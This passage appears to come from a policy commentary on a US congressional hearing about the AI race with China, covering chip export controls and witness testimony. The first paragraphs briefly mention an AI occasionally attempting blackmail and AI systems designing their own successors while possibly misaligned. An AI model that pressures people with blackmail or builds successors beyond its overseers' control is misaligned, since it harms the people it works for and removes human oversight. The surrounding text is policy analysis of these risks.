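Clark's later answers are hard to reconcile with his comparison to cars. When Representative Ro Khanna asked about mandatory outside checks on high-risk AI, Clark said the question illustrated the challenge of "weighing safety versus moving ahead as quickly as possible", and that it was too early to decide. He also told Representative Nathaniel Moran that nobody would want an AI to design its own successor if it occasionally tried blackmail. So Clark did see a trade-off, at least for the most advanced AI. *Congress Asks Better Questions*, a commentary from the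 safety side, praises much of his testimony but complains that he "constantly pulled back from the brink".

Moran asked Beall which red line America could not let China cross. Beall said the danger would start once AI could build its own successors. Moran agreed completely and added that America had to win the race. Beall meant that such an AI would itself be dangerous, whoever built it, but Moran took the line as a point China must not reach. American companies are now much closer to that line than they were in 2025.

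A member of Congress could have exposed the real disagreement by asking Mahnken whether he would still want speed if a model could design its successor and nobody could tell whether it was misaligned. The member could then have asked Clark what test result would persuade him to give up the lead. In his written statement, *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), Clark called winning "a necessary but not sufficient achievement", which leaves open what America should do if it can't win safely.

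### Allies and opponents on chips

All three witnesses supported export controls on chips, as did the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, who had introduced a bill to require location checks on advanced chips. Beall cited an estimate that smugglers had taken about 100,000 such chips, worth $2 billion, into China the previous year. Mahnken called export controls "extremely important" but doubted they would be enough, because Chinese chipmakers would improve.

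The alliance extends to people who reject the race. Scher and colleagues, who want a worldwide halt, would use export controls against countries that stayed outside their treaty. Alexander also mentions a Washington Examiner article that credited effective altruists, members of a charitable movement long interested in AI risk, with some of the strongest bills to preserve American supremacy in AI.

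Some of the people who talk most about winning, including Trump, Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, have been willing to sell China the chips it needs. According to Parekh, Huang has disagreed with Amodei about China and open-source AI all year.

Huang has a commercial interest in selling chips, but the disagreement is also about what winning means. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) says a country can win either by producing the open models that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first. He thinks China already leads in open models, since people downloaded the Chinese model Qwen three billion times in six months. Selling chips to China can count as progress to someone who wants the world to depend on American technology, but to someone who wants America to reach superintelligence first, it gives China the resource it most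 lacks.

Supporters of selling American chips to China argue that sales would discourage China from making its own. Alexander replies that China would buy American chips and still develop its own, because it is determined not to depend on foreigners. Other supporters say that too large an American lead would frighten China into catching up faster. Alexander points out that anyone who wants a small lead for this reason cannot also oppose safety rules because they would shrink it. A person who makes both arguments probably has some other underlying reason, such as a general dislike of regulation.

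Hawks and safety advocates who both support chip controls could still disagree about what the controls are for. Many hawks want to keep China behind indefinitely, while some safety advocates would relax the controls in return for inspections and limits on training. Beall told the committee that there could be "room for a discussion" with Beijing about superintelligence if governments could verify what they agreed. When another member asked what rules an international agreement on AI should contain, Mahnken answered that "we are so far from that at this point".
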